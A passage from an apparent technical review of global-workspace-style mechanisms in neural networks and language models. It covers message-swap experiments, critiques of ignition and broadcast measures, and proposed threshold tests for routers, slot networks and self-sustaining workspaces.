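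For the last test, they trained two models with one sending module and three receiving modules, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping a single message made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent without the swap. This is direct evidence of broadcast on a small scale, since several modules received the same content and each combined it with its own stored information.

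The swap also works in a network not designed around a workspace. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary transformer, name an object's owner and then find that person's locker code in a table. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They did not test a mixture-of-experts model.

### An unused broadcast

Another of He and Wu's designs has nearly the same parts, including four modules, four rounds, a soft competition with an empty option, and a broadcast to every module. But in this design one module reads all the records, and the output can read the workspace directly. He and Wu trained two such models on short stories in which people move around and pick things up. Together the models answered all 8,192 test questions correctly, and half of those questions required combining two facts.

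Neither setting the broadcast to zero for every module nor replacing it with the broadcast from another input changed any of the 2,048 answers. The workspace also had a slot for the question, and when the modules received nothing from that slot either, 2,017 answers were still correct. The module with all the records did both look-ups itself.

The output did make some use of the workspace. When both the modules and the output were cut off from it, the network lost 514 of the 2,048 answers, about a quarter. An ordinary ablation of the whole workspace would therefore have suggested that the modules relied on the broadcast, when they hardly used it.

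Ablation can also miss a broadcast that modules use. He and Wu gave two more models a second route between the modules with records and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples. With the workspace off, the trained models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Yet swapping a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer, so the modules were using the workspace even though they could answer almost as well without it.

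This affects how to read the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, which showed that networks with shared slots often learn better but did not show how the modules use the slots' contents. Tests by He and Wu used two models with a similar slot workspace. Swapping one message produced the hybrid answer in 235 of 512 cases in one model and 213 in the other, and swapping the sender's messages from three rounds raised these counts to 432 and 416. The modules had therefore learned to combine the slots' contents with their own records, although the content was spread over several rounds of writing.

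### Equal weights instead of competition

He and Wu also trained four models without competition for the workspace by fixing the weight of each module and of the empty option at 1/5. The table compares these models with the main ones on the same 2,048 questions.

| | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 488 | 495 |
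| Hybrid answers after swapping one message | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Hybrid answers after swapping three messages | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The models with equal weights were about as accurate as those with learned weights, depended on the workspace as much, and combined its content with their own records as often. The only clear difference was that a single message had less effect. With learned weights, nearly all the important content was in one message, while with equal weights it was spread over three rounds. Modules can therefore learn to use a broadcast without competition over what it contains.

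These models had little to select, so their results don't show that selection is unnecessary in general. Two of the four modules have no records, and the type of question determines which of the other two has to send. He and Wu examined the learned weights in an earlier set of four models, trained on less data. In the round that mattered most, the sending module always had the largest weight, on average between 0.956 and 0.995. The weights hardly varied from one input to another, so the competition had become close to a fixed choice of module for each type of question.

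Equal weights would probably work less well with many modules. If one module sends the relevant message and three others send unrelated messages of the same length, the sum of the unrelated messages is typically about 1.7 times as long as the relevant one. With 99 others, it is about ten times as long. The receivers could still pick out the relevant message if each module wrote in its own set of directions, but that becomes harder as the number of modules grows. A test of whether competition matters would need dozens of modules with something relevant to send, and questions that don't reveal in advance which modules to use.

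The earlier models also provide a rough measure of how a message's effect depends on its strength. With a weight of 0.01, a swapped message had 1 to 3 per cent of its full effect on the number of hybrid answers. With a weight of 0.3 it had 46 to 60 per cent, and with 0.97 it had the full effect. Each answer is either hybrid or not, so this gradual rise could still come from sharp thresholds that differ between questions. The model resets all its states after each token, so nothing in the workspace can persist beyond four rounds.

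Rahbar lists four requirements for abrupt ignition: a shared medium, limited capacity, competitive inhibition and self-amplifying activity. The model by He and Wu has a shared medium of limited size and a mild form of competition, but they did not test for self-amplification. They name ignition as one of the properties researchers could study next with the same approach.

### Removing slots from an agent

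The December 2025 study by Phua tried to measure ignition. Its grid-world agents, which had to remember two cues, performed almost perfectly with four workspace slots and much worse with two, and they failed completely with none.

Agents with zero slots performed near chance because Phua sent the cues only to the workspace, so they had no information about the cues. Two other kinds of agent that never had a workspace also performed near chance, for the same reason. The result for two slots is harder to interpret. Phua removed slots after training, so the agents had a smaller workspace than the one they had trained with. Part of the drop in performance may come from this mismatch and not from the reduced capacity.

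Ordinary storage can produce Phua's sign of ignition, a steep rise in the workspace's total activity. Let ‖W‖ be the length of the vector holding all the slots' contents, and suppose each new item is a vector of length 1 stored in an empty slot. As four slots fill, ‖W‖ goes from 0 to 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so the first item causes the steepest rise even though nothing amplifies it. With no slots, ‖W‖ is always zero. The measured values are also uncertain, since the 95 per cent intervals for four slots (0.06 to 0.26) and two slots (0.02 to 0.10) overlap.

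Phua's measure of broadcast has a similar problem. It looks at how evenly each slot's similarity to the other slots is divided among them:

Pᵢ = 1 − (sum of the squared shares).

With four equally similar slots, each slot divides its similarity among three others, which gives 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. With two slots, all the similarity goes to the only other slot, which gives 1 − 1² = 0. Phua measured 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two. The formula therefore accounts almost exactly for the collapse of "broadcast" at two slots, whatever the agent does. The index also compares the slots only with one another, so it doesn't measure whether any module reads them.

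*A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* avoids the problem with total activity by defining ignition by an abrupt spread of influence through the system. He and Wu's swaps measure this kind of influence by changing a message and recording how the receivers respond. Researchers could look for a threshold in a message's influence by raising its strength in small steps and recording each receiver's response.

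Phua added random noise to the slots after they had been written and just before the agents read them. Noise with a standard deviation of only about 4 per cent of that of the slots' activity reduced the accuracy of reports from 100 to 75 per cent, which shows that broadcast can spread errors from the workspace directly into an agent's decisions. The experiment does not show whether the stored contents are stable. A self-sustaining workspace might correct small disturbances by pulling activity back towards a stable state, but adding the noise so soon before reading left no time for this.

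### Three tests for ignition

Dehaene and Naccache suggest more direct tests for language models. The simplest is to present a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at increasing contrast. Activity in the early layers should rise steadily with contrast, while the content should appear in the workspace only above a threshold. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with stimuli at the threshold and check whether the responses fall into two groups. They could also ask the model to hold two contents at once. If the workspace is limited, the entry of one should hinder the other.

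Dehaene and Naccache proposed these tests for Claude, but the tests can also distinguish the three kinds of system compared here. The predictions below follow from how each system works.

| Test | Top-k router | Slot network | Self-sustaining workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded strength | A jump where the candidate overtakes a rival, but no threshold without rivals | A gradual rise once a module can write, unless training has given the gates a threshold | A threshold even without rivals, and a similar response to all stronger inputs |
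| Repeated trials at the threshold | The same result each time, unless noise breaks a tie | Similar blends each time, though noise can change which modules write | Either a full response or almost none, depending on earlier activity |
| Two contents at once | Up to k candidates win in each choice, and separate tokens usually don't compete | Both can enter, with more interference as the slots fill up | One enters, and the other has to wait or is lost |

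When k is greater than one, a candidate's weight in the router jumps from zero and then climbs gradually as its score rises. For example, if candidates A and B have scores of 2.0 and 1.9 under a top-2 rule, candidate C has zero weight until its score reaches 1.9. Its weight then jumps to about 0.48 as C replaces B, and rises gradually to 0.73 at a score of 3. Without B, C would win a place at any score. The decisive version of the test is therefore to remove the rivals, because a weak content would then win a place in the router but would still fail in a self-sustaining workspace.

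In a slot network, a module that can write gets a share of the slot that rises smoothly with its score. In the earlier driving example, the lane module competed for a slot with the sound module and two old slot contents, whose scores were 1.5, 1.0 and 0. As the lane module's score goes from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, its share of the proposal goes from 0.11 to 0.25, 0.47, 0.71 and 0.87. A hard cut-off on which modules can write would add a jump at the start of this rise. The gates could turn the gradual rise into a threshold, but only if they learn to do so in training. The test would be most informative for slot networks because their design does not determine the result.

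In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation of a self-sustaining workspace, the network sometimes ignited without any stimulus, and while ignited it could block outside stimuli. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something obvious. Even a strong stimulus can therefore fail to enter the workspace because of activity already there. A top-k router without a memory would not show this effect, since its choice depends only on the current scores.

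Some results already exist for the test with two contents. According to Dehaene and Naccache, Claude did moderately worse when it had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. This suggests limited capacity but doesn't identify the mechanism. A slot network would also do somewhat worse as its slots filled up, and almost any system does worse when two tasks share a resource. To find evidence of ignition, researchers would have to check whether one content is completely absent while the other is present, and whether the content that arrived first keeps its place when the second is stronger.

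None of the three tests removes the stimulus to see whether its content persists. A delay test, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, comes closer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested it after Dehaene and Naccache proposed a similar test used on people and animals. However, Dehaene and Naccache note that all earlier words remain available to a transformer's attention, so a model could pass by attending to the first word only when it is needed, without having held its content in the meantime. A stricter test would block attention to the first word after it has had its effect, which would be equivalent to removing the stimulus.

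### Repeating a trial in a deterministic network

A person played the same faint sound twice may notice it only once. A language model with fixed parameters should give the same internal response to the same text each time, so repeated trials at the threshold need another source of variation. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (Van Rooyen, 2026) adapts the listening test of Sergent and colleagues by varying the texts. Each text gives clues about an unnamed concept, and the number of clues takes the place of loudness.

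This introduces a new source of error. Suppose easy concepts reach the midpoint of their response after two clues and hard ones after six. Each concept's response is σ(clues − midpoint), where σ is the sigmoid function. With four clues, the easy concepts have a response of 0.88 and the hard ones 0.12. The responses form two groups even though each concept's response rises smoothly with the number of clues instead of switching between two states.

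Van Rooyen measured how often this would mislead researchers. The statistical models from the human study falsely detected two states in 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets whose responses varied smoothly. They did so in 651 of the 1,000 datasets where thresholds varied most between concepts. An adapted test had no false positives and detected two states in 599 of 600 easy examples that really had them, but its estimates of uncertainty were too narrow in half of the smooth settings. Van Rooyen has not yet reported confirmatory results from a language model.

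The same problem affects the two groups of responses that Gurnee and colleagues found when they blended countries. The responses came from different sentences, and some sentences may have favoured one country more than others did. The sharp switch within the blends is therefore better evidence of competition than the two groups are.

Rounding errors naturally cause routing in a mixture of experts to vary. When Ma and colleagues ran the same text through two programs, the programs sent each token to different experts in about six layers on average. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, repeated runs can therefore fall into two groups, but the groups differ in which expert is selected, not in whether a content enters the workspace.

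Selecting different experts may barely change a layer's output. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models made by merging others, and compared the experts they chose with those an original model would have used. It measured the cosine similarity between outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The experts that traded places had very different outputs, with an average similarity of at most 0.10 even for the closest pairs. But the combined outputs of all the selected experts had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. This was 0.11 to 0.15 higher than for random selections with the same number of experts in common, so this overlap explains only part of the similarity. A threshold test on a router should therefore check whether the layer's output falls into two groups, as well as whether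 the list of selected experts does.
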